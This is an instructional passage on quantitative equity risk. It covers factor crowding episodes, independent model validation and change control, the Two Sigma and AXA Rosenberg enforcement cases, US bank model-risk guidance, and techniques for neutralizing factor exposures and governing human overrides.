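These figures quickly show whether a portfolio depends on a few companies. The portfolio in the 500-stock example does not, since its effective number of holdings is about 318 and its largest position is a little over 2% of the fund's capital. Its concentration comes from characteristics the companies share.

A sector breakdown may not reveal a theme either. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) divides companies involved in AI into ten groups, including hardware, data-center infrastructure and energy providers. A standard sector report would spread these companies across technology, industrials, utilities and other sectors, though many of their shares rose and fell together in 2026. To check for a theme, the manager can add a theme index to the return regression or sum the portfolio's weights in the index's members.

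### When other funds hold the same bet

None of these measures shows who else owns the stocks. Crowding means that similar funds together hold positions so large, relative to normal trading, that if some funds sell their portfolios, the others could lose heavily.

The standard example is August 2007. According to Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?*, which summarizes Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo's analysis, the trouble probably began outside quantitative investing. Mortgage-related losses seem to have forced a hedge fund to sell its positions, including a quantitative stock portfolio. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. Many of those funds had borrowed heavily and had to sell too, just as buyers were withdrawing.

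Acadian also examined one of its own value signals during the crisis, with exposure to the standard value factor, market beta and company size removed. The residual had performed well over the long run but fell sharply on August 8 and 9, 2007. Neutralizing a signal doesn't help if other investors have the same residual.

Acadian nevertheless argues that fears of crowding are overstated. Its data, which run mostly through 2025, show no surge of money into quantitative strategies like the one before 2007. Funds' results differed as much as usual, and short sellers' borrowing of the stocks that typical quantitative signals rank poorly was not unusually high. Hedge-fund leverage was at a record, but investors could not withdraw their money as quickly, and banks were less indebted. The firm also distinguishes crowding from a shared exposure that loses money because the market moves against it.

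The firm adds that some overlap is a sign of a good forecast. Suppose 50 funds estimate the same expected returns, each with independent errors whose variance is nine times that of the true values. Any two funds' estimates would have a correlation of 0.1. But the true values would have a correlation of 0.92 with the average of the 50 estimates, because the errors mostly cancel in the average. If machine learning makes a fund's forecasts more accurate, it may therefore increase the fund's overlap with other funds.

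This is a good argument against judging a manager by overlap alone, but Acadian sells quantitative strategies and has an interest in reassuring clients. The data also predate the losses in the second half of 2026. And the thought experiment is about expected returns, while a fund that invests borrowed money can fail before those returns arrive.

### The losses of summer 2025

From June 1 to July 25, 2025, quantitative long-short funds lost an estimated 4.2% while US stocks rose by about 8%. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) attributes the losses to several styles moving against these funds. Volatile and heavily shorted stocks did well, while profitable companies and recent winners lagged. Several of these moves were about twice the risk model's volatility forecasts or more.

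MSCI also found that, among the fifth of stocks with the most short selling, those that were also volatile rose by more than the sum of the separate effects of short selling and volatility. A fund that was short such stocks would have lost more than a linear risk model predicted.

MSCI reports that 84% of the heavily shorted stocks had at least one of six risky characteristics, such as high volatility or low momentum. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 82% of all stocks would have at least one if each characteristic applied independently to a quarter of the market. The real characteristics overlap, so the share for all stocks would be lower, but MSCI doesn't give it.

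As evidence of crowding, MSCI points out that stocks at the extremes of several styles moved less closely together as the episode went on, which would fit funds closing similar positions. But MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, so it could not confirm this or tell whether any losing positions came from learned factors.

### The losses of 2026

Shares connected with AI hardware rose by roughly 106% in the first half of 2026 and fell by about 20% in the five weeks to July 28. At the end of June, MSCI's crowding score for high-beta stocks was 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is elevated but not extreme. Sales growth at the hardest-hit companies remained strong, and MSCI concluded that investors were closing a crowded trade rather than losing faith in AI.

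Hedge funds specializing in technology, media and telecommunications lost about 10% in July, according to Institutional Investor, citing data from the research firm PivotalPath. PivotalPath's measure of crowded trades fell by 10.6% and its momentum factor by 10.3%. PivotalPath's models had projected that these funds would lose 9% in a selloff. The exposure could therefore be measured in advance, even though the funds' net exposure (long positions minus short positions) made them look safer.

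October was worse for quantitative funds. Systematic stock funds lost 3.6% and funds run by human stock pickers 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since the bank began tracking them in 2016. PivotalPath's index of market-neutral stock funds fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* named the unwinding of crowded AI positions and a reversal in momentum as causes.

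Different kinds of funds also began to lose money on the same days. From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. This happened three times in 2026 by mid-October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a HedgeCo article on Goldman's data. The effective number of bets had fallen for an investor who spreads money across such funds.

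But some large quantitative firms made money in October. D.E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7% and Quantedge gained 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Hedge funds of all kinds lost more than 3% in the week to November 20, bringing their loss for the month so far to about 4%, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

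Volatility-control funds, which reduce their holdings whenever prices swing more widely, had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. These computer-driven funds follow fixed rules about how much of the market to own rather than picking stocks, so their sales aren't evidence about learned factors, though they can push down the prices of stocks that such factors chose.

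### What connects the losses to learned factors

None of these accounts separates the results of machine-found signals from those of hand-written ones. In 2007, the funds mostly traded well-known ideas such as value and momentum. In October 2026, human stock pickers lost almost exactly as much as systematic funds, so it is hard to blame the losses on how the funds found their signals.

China is the most suggestive case because some of its quantitative managers rely heavily on AI. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that in October 2026, quantitative funds tracking the CSI 1000 fell by 16.7% and market-neutral funds lost 3% to 5%. All six types of long-only strategy trailed their benchmarks, by up to 4.4 percentage points. The falling market can't explain those shortfalls, so the funds' choice of stocks must have contributed.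 But the figures don't show which funds used learned factors or which stocks those factors favoured. Funds tracking the CSI 2000, an index of small companies, were still 18.5 percentage points ahead of it for the year to the end of October.

A fund can check its own signals with data that outsiders lack. It can record each signal's daily profit separately, compare learned with hand-written signals on the worst days, and regress the profits of both on an index of crowded stocks. If the learned signals lose more than the hand-written ones after the fund adjusts for their usual volatility and measured style exposures, they probably share a bet that the risk model misses.

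## Auditing the model before and after it goes live

Tests of exposure, capacity and concentration describe a model on the day they are run, but researchers later change the code and the market changes. The person who runs the tests may also be paid if the model trades. In an audit, people who did not build the model run the tests in a fixed order and leave a record that others can check. Banks call the testing part validation.

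### From inventory entry to approval

An audit starts with the model's entry in the inventory, a list of every model the firm uses or is developing. The entry names the owner, the funds that trade on the model, the data it reads and the exact version. For a learned factor, it should also give the number of candidates tried in the search. If a program tests 1,000 unrelated and worthless formulas, the best of them will have a $t$-statistic of about 3.2 on average, which would look convincing if only one formula had been tested. Data not used in the search give a fairer estimate, but only if the researchers test one chosen candidate on them, or at most a few.

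The owner then writes down the factor's purpose and the exposures it should have, before the validator has measured any.

Next, the validator rebuilds the factor from its written description, with new code and a separate copy of the data. If the factor is a formula, the two versions should rank the stocks almost identically. Any stock on which they differ needs an explanation, often missing data or a recent stock split. If the factor is a neural network, the validator first runs the stored weights on the separate data, which should reproduce the scores exactly. The validator then retrains the network from scratch. The new scores will differ because training starts from random numbers, but the exposures and IC should be roughly the same. If the exposures change a lot from one training run to the next, the fund's bets depend partly on chance.

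The validator runs the exposure and capacity tests on the rebuilt version, so that a bug in the developer's code can't affect the results. A committee then approves one version for named funds, up to a stated amount of capital and until an expiry date. The committee needs the power to refuse and at least one member who can follow the mathematics.

### Changes, monitoring and retirement

After approval, no one should be able to alter the live model alone. The fund can detect changes with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone edits a single character. The fund stores the fingerprint at approval and compares it with a new one before each day's trading. The fingerprint has to cover parameters and data settings as well as code. Anyone who wants a change states the reason and attaches the portfolio before and after the change, and someone else approves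 it. If the fund retrains a network every month, the committee can approve the training procedure instead of each new version, with a limit on how far each version's scores may move from those of the previous one.

Monitoring compares the live model with what the owner and validator wrote down. The committee needs to agree in advance on a threshold and an action for each measure, because managers will find reasons to delay acting on losses and to avoid questioning profits.

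The fund also records when it will retire the factor and how quickly it will sell the positions. It keeps the old code, parameters and data so that it can rerun past trades. Keeping the factor's entry in the inventory also helps the fund recognize the formula if a later search finds it again.

### An example record

The factor in this record, LF-27, and all its numbers are invented. The factor uses a corrected form of the rank product, $(0.5-R)\times V$, with a 20-day return instead of the five-day one.

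| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Language-model agent; 1,000 candidates; one finalist tested on 500 untouched trading days |
| Formula | $(0.5-R)\times V$, with $R$ the rank by 20-day return and $V$ the rank by median dollar volume over 60 days |
| Purpose | Buy heavily traded losers and short heavily traded winners, to predict the next day's return |
| Expected exposures | Short-term reversal +0.87; size and volume near zero on average |
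| Stocks | 500, each trading at least $20 million a day |
| Independent rebuild | Rank correlation of 0.9998 with the developer's scores; the differences came from one stock split |
| Measured exposures | Reversal +0.85, size +0.04, $R^2$ 0.72 |
| Prediction | IC 0.010; simple reversal 0.009; residual IC 0.004 |
| Capacity | $200 million on each side, in 50 stocks of $4 million; slowest exit two days at 10% of volume |
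| Approval | Version 1.0, one fund, 12 months |

If the two ranks are independent, algebra gives an expected reversal exposure of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.87, measured as the score's correlation with $0.5-R$. So LF-27 is mostly ordinary short-term reversal, restricted to shares that are easy to trade. The committee may still want that, but the record makes it hard for anyone to describe the factor later as a discovery.

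| Measure | Expected | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Match | Any mismatch | Run the last approved version |
| Rank correlation with the validator's rebuild | 0.9998 | Below 0.99 on any day | Investigate the same day |
| Reversal exposure | 0.87 | Outside 0.80–0.93 three days running | Review within two days |
| Size exposure, 20-day average | 0 | Beyond ±0.15 | Review within two days |
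| Highest correlation with another live signal | 0.35 | Above 0.50 | No new capital until explained |
| Slowest exit | 2 days | Above 3 days | Reduce the position |
| Bias statistic, 60 days | 1.0 | Above 1.3 | Test for a missing risk factor |
| Cost per dollar traded, 60 days | 0.03% | Above 0.05% | Review trading |
| Average IC, 250 days | 0.010 | Below 0 | Decide on retirement |

The size trigger uses an average because LF-27's lean toward large or small companies will swing. For example, it buys large companies after a month in which they fell. The cost trigger is derived from the expected profit. If daily returns have a spread of 2% across stocks, the return gap between the top and bottom tenths is about 3.5 × 0.010 × 2%, or 0.07% a day, which is $140,000 on $200 million. The fund replaces about a quarter of its holdings each day and so trades about $200 million, which makes the break-even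 cost 0.07% of the amount traded.

The last trigger is by far the weakest. If the daily IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over 250 days has a standard error of 0.006. The average for a healthy LF-27 would fall below zero in about one yearly check out of 17, and the average for a version that had stopped predicting anything would do so only half the time. Other triggers detect an altered parameter the next morning and a changed exposure within days or weeks, so the triggers unrelated to profit provide most of the protection.

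Adding more triggers produces more false alarms. If each of the nine had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, and they were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in 37% of quarters, which is often enough that people stop reading them.

### Two Sigma: models that changed after approval

Two Sigma forecasts prices with many models at once, so each new model is supposed to add something the others don't. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that the researcher Jian Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, the changes made the models effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, although Wu told the firm that their forecasts were unique.

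An invented example shows why a copy can look valuable. Suppose an existing signal has an IC of 0.030, and a new model contains an unrelated idea with an IC of 0.005. If the new model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the existing signal, its IC is

$$0.9\times 0.030+\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\times 0.005\approx 0.029.$$

A firm that pays researchers for raw information coefficient (IC) would reward this model almost as well as the original. The two signals have a correlation of 0.9, but the fund treats them as unrelated when it averages them. The standard deviation of their average across stocks is 38% higher than it would be if the correlation were 0. If the fund sizes its positions by the forecast, they are also 38% larger, and nearly all of them rely on the original signal.

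According to the SEC, the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. They cost certain clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Press reports in 2023 put the unplanned gains in other funds at about $450 million, partly in funds that the firm ran for its own staff. A control that reacts only to losses would not have detected these gains.

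Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu altered the models' parameters after the firm approved and released them, tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm uncovered the scheme. The office says Wu received about $23 million in pay for one year. In September 2025, prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive.

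In a December 2023 court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Wu said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If that is true, it may help Wu in court, but it makes the firm's controls look worse.

The SEC had already criticized those controls in a January 2025 order against Two Sigma, which the firm settled for $90 million in penalties. According to ThinkAdvisor, staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, and the firm took four years to act. So the main missing control was a limit on who could change a live model. Reviewing the code would not have been enough, because the parameters were stored separately.

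Change control, with a fingerprint that included the database, would have caught this. The correlation trigger in the LF-27 record is a useful backup because, with 500 stocks, one day of scores is enough to tell a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.35. Because the test data were misleading, the fund needs the independent rebuild, in which the validator chooses the data. It also needs a log that researchers can add to but not edit, to stop anyone from covering up earlier changes.

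### AXA Rosenberg: risk controls that stopped working

The fraud at AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative manager in Orinda, California, followed an accidental coding error. The firm's model had the usual parts: a program that scored companies, a risk model and an optimizer. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others sent percentages. The optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals but didn't, so it gave far too little weight to common factor risks, such as industry and country risks.

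The 500-stock portfolio from the discussion of missing risk factors, where size had a volatility of 4%, illustrates how much such a slip can matter. If the optimizer treats 0.04 as 0.04%, size appears to have a hundredth of its true volatility and a ten-thousandth of its variance. The divisor that limits the size bet drops from 0.89 to 0.09, and the portfolio takes 9.9 times as much size exposure as it should. The SEC didn't give the figures in the firm's code in its order, but it said that the error effectively eliminated a key component for managing risk.

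Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations missed the error. A simulation can easily miss it because a portfolio with too much industry risk still looks plausible and may even do well for a while. A better test is to double one factor's volatility in the risk model and run the optimizer again. In the 500-stock example, the size exposure should fall by 73%. With the scaling error, it would fall by only 0.3%, showing the validator that the optimizer was giving the factor's risk almost no weight.

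An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the existing risk model with its planned replacement, and wanted to fix it immediately. In *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the SEC found that Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told those who knew about the error to keep quiet, wait for the new version, and not inform the chief investment officer. In early October, when a director asked about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

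Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries. Staff blamed market volatility and told at least one client that the controls on factor risk were working. In September 2009 the investment committee approved a change that corrected the error for US portfolios, but some members didn't know there had been an error. The firm corrected the other portfolios in late October or early November. The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm later told SEC examiners who had arrived for an inspection, and it told clients two weeks after that, in April 2010.

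The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and was barred from the industry. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) later called these the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

An independent rebuild in 2007 would probably have caught the error before it cost anything. Failing that, a live monitoring trigger on industry exposure would have gone off long before June 2009. The concealment is a harder problem, because the firm already required staff to report any control failure with an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000, and they broke that rule. A change record showing portfolios before and after the change might have helped, because the committee would have seen industry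 exposures shrink and could have asked why.

But the people who might have asked had little access. Only a small group around Rosenberg, none of whom had compliance duties, could see all the code, and the investment committee rarely met. A London team that reported to the chief investment officer did start testing the model because of the complaints, and by August 2009 it was close to finding the error. The settlement required the firm to set up an anonymous reporting channel and hire an outside consultant to review how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

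### The US bank guidance of April 2026

Banks have the most developed written standards for such audits. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, validation evaluates whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are, usually before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model sooner should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely.

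Validators assess whether the model is conceptually sound, including its design, assumptions and choice of data. For some models, the guidance allows measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models, which may be more practical than examining the theory. This is sensible for neural networks, which often have no theory to examine. Validators also compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and the bank keeps monitoring performance as markets and its own activities change. If results drift outside the bank's thresholds, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. The guidance sets no thresholds, so a fund that wants numbers like those for LF-27 has to work them out itself.

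Two other ideas in the guidance apply well to learned factors. The first, "effective challenge", is criticism from people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective about it, and the standing to get it changed. Rosenberg's employees had the expertise but not the standing. The second is that banks should assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. The same problem arises when twenty signals amount to two bets.

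The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can apply to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It isn't binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, but regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from the 2011 guidance, which examiners had long treated as if it were law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its more detailed handbook, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A fund can still use the old documents as checklists.

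A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they would soon ask the public about banks' use of these systems. Since then, the OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for what it calls Super Intelligence, including AI agents. The framework covers market activities and extends model risk management to these systems, so they are no longer without guidance, at least at the OCC's banks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

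### A formula that an agent found

The footnote is hard to apply to a factor like LF-27, a fixed formula that came from a language-model agent. The agent falls outside SR 26-2, but the formula contains no generative AI and behaves the same whether a person or a program wrote it. Under the natural reading, a bank trading on the formula should treat it like any other quantitative model.

That reading can be disputed, because SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Someone could argue that a formula from a blind search has no theory behind it and therefore needs no validation, which would exempt the formulas that people understand least. The better answer is that the formula has a statistical basis, even if nobody can explain it, because the search chose it for its statistical ability to predict returns.

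If a fund lets an agent choose new formulas each day after approval, the committee learns little about tomorrow's formula by validating today's. AlphaPilot, for example, moved from momentum to reversal formulas within one session. The committee therefore needs to approve the agent itself. The audit would have to cover the data the agent can access, the limits on what it may submit, and a complete log of its attempts. The validator could also run the agent many times on past dates and measure the exposures of every formula it chose. A fund can avoid much of this work by using the agent only for research and freezing the formula before trading starts.

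### Rules that bind fund managers

Most fund managers aren't banks, so SR 26-2 doesn't apply to them directly. The main US law for them is the Investment Advisers Act, which makes advisers fiduciaries. The SEC's Rule 206(4)-7 requires advisers to have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to review them every year. The rule doesn't mention models, but the SEC used it against AXA Rosenberg's research company, arguing that the coding process itself was a serious risk to clients. An adviser that tells clients its model controls a risk therefore needs a way to check that it does. US mutual funds must also stop buying illiquid investments once these reach 15% of net assets.

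The European Union's directives on alternative funds (AIFMD) and retail funds (UCITS) require managers to run stress tests and, with some allowance for small firms, to keep risk management separate from portfolio management. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers most fund managers and requires them to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. Of all these rules, it comes closest to the control that Two Sigma lacked. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require testing and emergency shutdown controls, but they mainly cover investment firms, along with fund managers that trade as direct members of an exchange. They also focus on orderly trading, which is possible even when a firm badly misunderstands its model's forecasts. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring, but not stock selection, as a high-risk use.

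The United Kingdom kept its own versions of the EU's fund and algorithmic-trading rules after leaving. It also makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas, so at least one person has a strong reason to ask for the audit record. The Bank of England's principles for model risk, the closest British counterpart to SR 26-2, are for banks and don't apply to ordinary fund managers.

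These rules require a manager to have a process and to tell clients the truth about it, but none of them requires a regression on size or a limit on $R^2$.

### Asking a manager to reconstruct one trade

An investor choosing a fund usually can't see its audit records. The CFA Institute blog post *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (August 2026) proposes a simple test. The investor names a trade from the last quarter and asks which signals led to it, what factors were present and why the model decided as it did. The investor should pick the trade, because a manager can prepare a general description of the model and reuse it for years.

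In a strong answer, the manager reconstructs the decision from named signals and gives an economic reason why they should have led to this trade. In a standard answer, the manager identifies the signals but struggles to give the reason. According to the post, that is acceptable for some complex models if someone on the team can be asked for the reason. In a concerning answer, the manager cites overall performance instead, or admits that the firm trusts the output without understanding it. SHAP values alone don't count as an explanation, for the reasons Rudin gave.

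The reconstruction is the valuable part, so the investor should ask to see it and not just hear the firm's explanation of the trade. To produce it, the firm must have kept the data as they stood on the trade date, the model version, the risk model and the constraints. If the approved version, run on those data, gives the trade that the fund made, then nobody has quietly altered the model in a way that affected that trade. Two Sigma would probably have failed this test on many trades between 2021 and 2023, if the SEC's account is right.

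The economic reason is much weaker evidence, since an articulate person can find one for nearly any trade. AXA Rosenberg's clients asked about their industry positions and received plausible answers that were false.

Insisting on an economic reason can even penalize an honest manager. Suppose two stocks have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.8, with scores of 1 and 0.5. The optimizer's weights are proportional to

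$$1-0.8\times 0.5=0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5-0.8\times 1=-0.3,$$

so it shorts the second stock although the model expects it to rise. The correct explanation is that the short position hedges the first stock, and no story about the second company would be true.

A reader also learns little about the portfolio from a good answer about one trade. A manager could accurately explain why the average-daily-range rule bought Alder without mentioning the rule's bet on small companies. Whether the trade made money doesn't matter much either, because a model with an IC of 0.02 gets the direction of a stock's relative return right about 50.6% of the time.

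The investor can make the test harder by asking the manager to predict how far the stock's 20-day return would have had to rise for LF-27 to short it instead. The manager answers, then changes that one number and reruns the model while the investor watches. The answer will be close if the manager understands the model, but not if they have only prepared a story. The investor would learn more from a few such questions about small, thinly traded holdings than from a long account of the fund's best trade.

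## Setting limits, neutralizing exposures and overriding the model

If an audit finds that a learned factor leans further toward small companies than the fund intended, the fund can correct this in the training objective, the scores, the optimizer's constraints or the final orders. An exposure that the fund removes at one step can return at the next.

### Four places to intervene

In training, a researcher can replace each stock's return with the part that known styles don't explain, so that the model isn't rewarded for a lucky style bet. The model's scores can still be correlated with those styles, however. If a linear regression includes size among its inputs, its scores will be uncorrelated with size in the training data, because the target is. The average-daily-range rule has no size input to offset its correlation with size, so a search using this target could still return it.

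A penalty on the exposures themselves would count against such a rule:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\gamma\sum_k \mathrm{corr}(f_\theta, X_k)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training error, $f_\theta$ the scores, $X_k$ a style and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty works only on the training data, though, and a flexible model can satisfy it while keeping a curved exposure that a correlation misses. Changing the limit also means retraining the model, which is too slow for an emergency.

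Neutralizing the scores takes a few lines of code and works on any model, even one the fund bought and can't retrain. The manager can change the strength of the neutralization daily. But it removes only linear exposure to the listed styles, and the optimizer can bring that exposure back.

A constraint in the optimizer limits the planned holdings directly:

$$\Bigl|\sum_i (w_i-b_i)\,X_{ik}\Bigr|\le c_k,$$

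where $b_i$ is the weight of stock $i$ in the benchmark, or zero for a fund without one. If this is the only constraint and it binds, the portfolio of a fund without a benchmark is

$$w=\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu X_k).$$

The limit therefore has the same effect as subtracting some of the style from the score, except that the amount subtracted, $\mu$, also depends on the risk model. $\mu$ is also the gain in the optimizer's objective from loosening the limit by one unit.

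A portfolio can meet a zero-exposure constraint and still hold only companies far from the average. For example, three dollars in companies one standard deviation below average size offset one dollar in a company three standard deviations above it. The size exposure is zero, but three-quarters of the money is in small companies. Constraints can also conflict so that no portfolio satisfies them all. The fund should therefore decide beforehand which one to relax.

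A check on the final orders works even if every earlier step has failed. For example, it can reject any order above 10% of a stock's daily volume without using any information about the model. But it tests each order separately, so it would let through a hundred individually acceptable purchases of small companies. A rejected order also comes back the next day, because the holdings still differ from the optimizer's target.

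A fund can combine these methods. It can use a neutral training target to avoid bets it never wants, set binding limits in the optimizer, where they work best, and use order checks to catch errors.

### Removing part of an exposure

Neutralization doesn't have to be complete. With $X$ for the matrix of standardized styles and $p$ for the proportion to remove, the partly neutralized score is

$$s_p=s-p\,X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top s.$$

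The term after $p$ is the fitted part of the score regression. In the example with size and volume, the styles explained 26% of the variance of the scores, and the fitted part contributed 0.0213 of the raw IC of 0.030. The IC that remains is

$$IC(p)=\frac{0.030-0.0213\,p}{\sqrt{0.74+0.26\,(1-p)^2}}.$$

| Removed | Correlation with size | $R^2$ | IC when small, thinly traded stocks do better | IC when they do worse |
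|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.45 | 0.26 | 0.030 | −0.013 |
| Half | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.022 | −0.002 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In the last column, the ICs of size and volume are reversed and the residual IC stays at 0.010. Removing half the exposure doesn't quite halve the correlation with size, because the total variance of the score shrinks too.

If a manager has no view on whether small companies will do better or worse, complete neutralization is the best choice in this example. Its average IC over the two cases is the highest, though only just, and its IC is the same in both. Removing half the exposure makes sense for a fund that expects small companies to do better but doesn't want to rely on it.

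The manager can also start from a limit and work out $p$. To keep the correlation with size within ±0.15, the fund would have to remove about 71% of the exposure, which leaves an IC of 0.017. *Model Diagnostics*, a discussion on the hedge fund Numerai's forum, describes a program that does this for many inputs at once. It starts by subtracting nothing, then adjusts a linear model until every remaining exposure is below the limit.

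### How Numerai does it

Numerai trades on a combination of scores from outside data scientists and pays them according to how well their scores perform. Paying for raw predictions would attract style bets, so Numerai builds neutralization into both the pay and the data.

Participants in Numerai's main tournament train models on the company's own features. Numerai's *Feature Neutral Correlation (FNC)* explains how the company measures what a model adds to those features. The measure is a residual IC, with the features as the controls and Numerai's own target in place of raw returns. Numerai says it uses this measure because single features predict inconsistently, so a model that relies heavily on them is likely to do badly. The calculation removes only linear relationships, so a model that just adds up features would have almost nothing left, but curved relationships and interactions remain,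 including unwanted ones.

Participants in a second tournament, Signals, can use any data. Numerai's *Scoring* says the company neutralizes their scores to commercial risk factors such as size, value and momentum, to countries and sectors, and to signals it already has. It warns that a signal with strong predictive power can therefore score poorly. According to Numerai's *Data*, the October 2026 version includes a 300-column matrix for this purpose. The listed factors include market value, 20-day average volume, trading impact and several kinds of momentum. The training target is also neutral to most of these factors, so neutralization affects both the training objective and the scores.

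Neutral scores turned out not to be enough. Numerai's *Introducing Alpha*, from 2025, explains that some signals predicted neutral returns well but earned everything in small, illiquid stocks, where a fund of Numerai's size could trade little. The company therefore introduced a weight $v_i$ for each stock, higher for stocks that trade heavily and have low stock-specific volatility. With $s'$ for the rescaled ranks, $N$ for the neutralizing matrix and $\circ$ for multiplication stock by stock, the positions are

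$$w=v\circ\bigl(s'-NN^\top(v\circ s')\bigr).$$

If a fund neutralized a score in the ordinary way and then multiplied it by the weights, the exposures would return. Numerai says it built $N$ to account for the weights. This presumably means that $N^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,N$ is the identity matrix, in which case $N^\top w=0$ and the positions themselves are neutral.

Numerai planned to change the payout formula again in late September 2026, and from October 3 it reduces positive payouts for signals whose neutralized part changes a lot from week to week. It also warns participants that repeatedly using its historical test leads to overfitting. The same applies to a manager who tries twenty values of $p$ on one backtest.

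### From a neutral score to an exposed portfolio

A long-only fund can't short stocks, so it can end up tilted toward small companies even when its score is neutral on size. Suppose a benchmark holds ten large companies at 9.5% each and ten small ones at 0.5% each, and their returns are independent and equally risky. Half of each group scores +1 and half −1, so the score is neutral on size. If the fund could short, the optimizer would add 2 percentage points to the benchmark weight of each high-scoring stock and subtract 2 from each low-scoring one. But a long-only fund can cut a small company by only 0.5 points, so most of the money for the high-scoring small companies has to come from large ones. The best long-only portfolio adds 1.5 points to each high-scoring stock and subtracts 2.5 from each low-scoring large one. Small companies then make up 10% of the fund instead of 5%.

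Position caps can create an exposure in a balanced portfolio. Suppose a long-short fund has ten long positions of $3 million each and thirty short positions of $1 million each, all in small companies, so each side totals $30 million. A cap of $2 million per stock reduces the long side to $20 million and leaves the short side unchanged, making the fund net short small companies by $10 million.

Trading costs tend to preserve old exposures. If a fund neutralizes its score for the first time today, its holdings still reflect yesterday's score. When selling a small company's shares costs 2% and the forecast gain from the sale is 0.5%, the optimizer keeps them. The fund may stay exposed for months, and a report on the scores alone would not show it.

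In all three cases, a constraint on the holdings would limit the exposure, at the cost of a lower forecast return or more trading.

### Three kinds of override

An override is a human decision to change, cap or switch off the trades a model would have made. A manager can block an order based on a wrong price without doubting the model. Suppose a data supplier fails to adjust for a ten-for-one stock split. The stock would appear to have fallen 90%, and LF-27, the invented factor that buys heavily traded losers, would rank it near the top. Blocking that trade restores what the model would have done with correct data.

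Cutting every position by the same percentage lowers the fund's risk but expresses no opinion about any stock. Replacing the model's view means that a person expects a particular stock or style to do something the model doesn't predict. These decisions need different rules, such as these for LF-27:

| | Bad data | Overall risk | A different view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Trader or data analyst | Risk officer | Portfolio manager, with a second signature |
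| Trigger | Two data sources disagree | Volatility, leverage or loss passes a written threshold | A stated fact that is missing from the model's data |
| Permitted change | Stop one stock's order | Cut all positions by the same percentage | Change one position by up to half |
| Expiry | One day | Ten trading days | Five trading days |

People can be tempted to use the wrong column. A trader who dislikes a stock may call its data suspicious, and a manager who has lost confidence in small companies may call selling them a risk reduction. An independent reviewer should therefore check which column they chose.

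Before the order goes out, the person overriding the model writes down the time, the model's order, the changed order, the reason, the evidence and the expected result. A program then calculates the portfolio's exposures with and without the change. Once the change is approved, the program makes it and sets an expiry date, on which the position returns to the model's target unless someone submits a new request. Without an expiry date, an override can become a permanent change to the model that was never validated.

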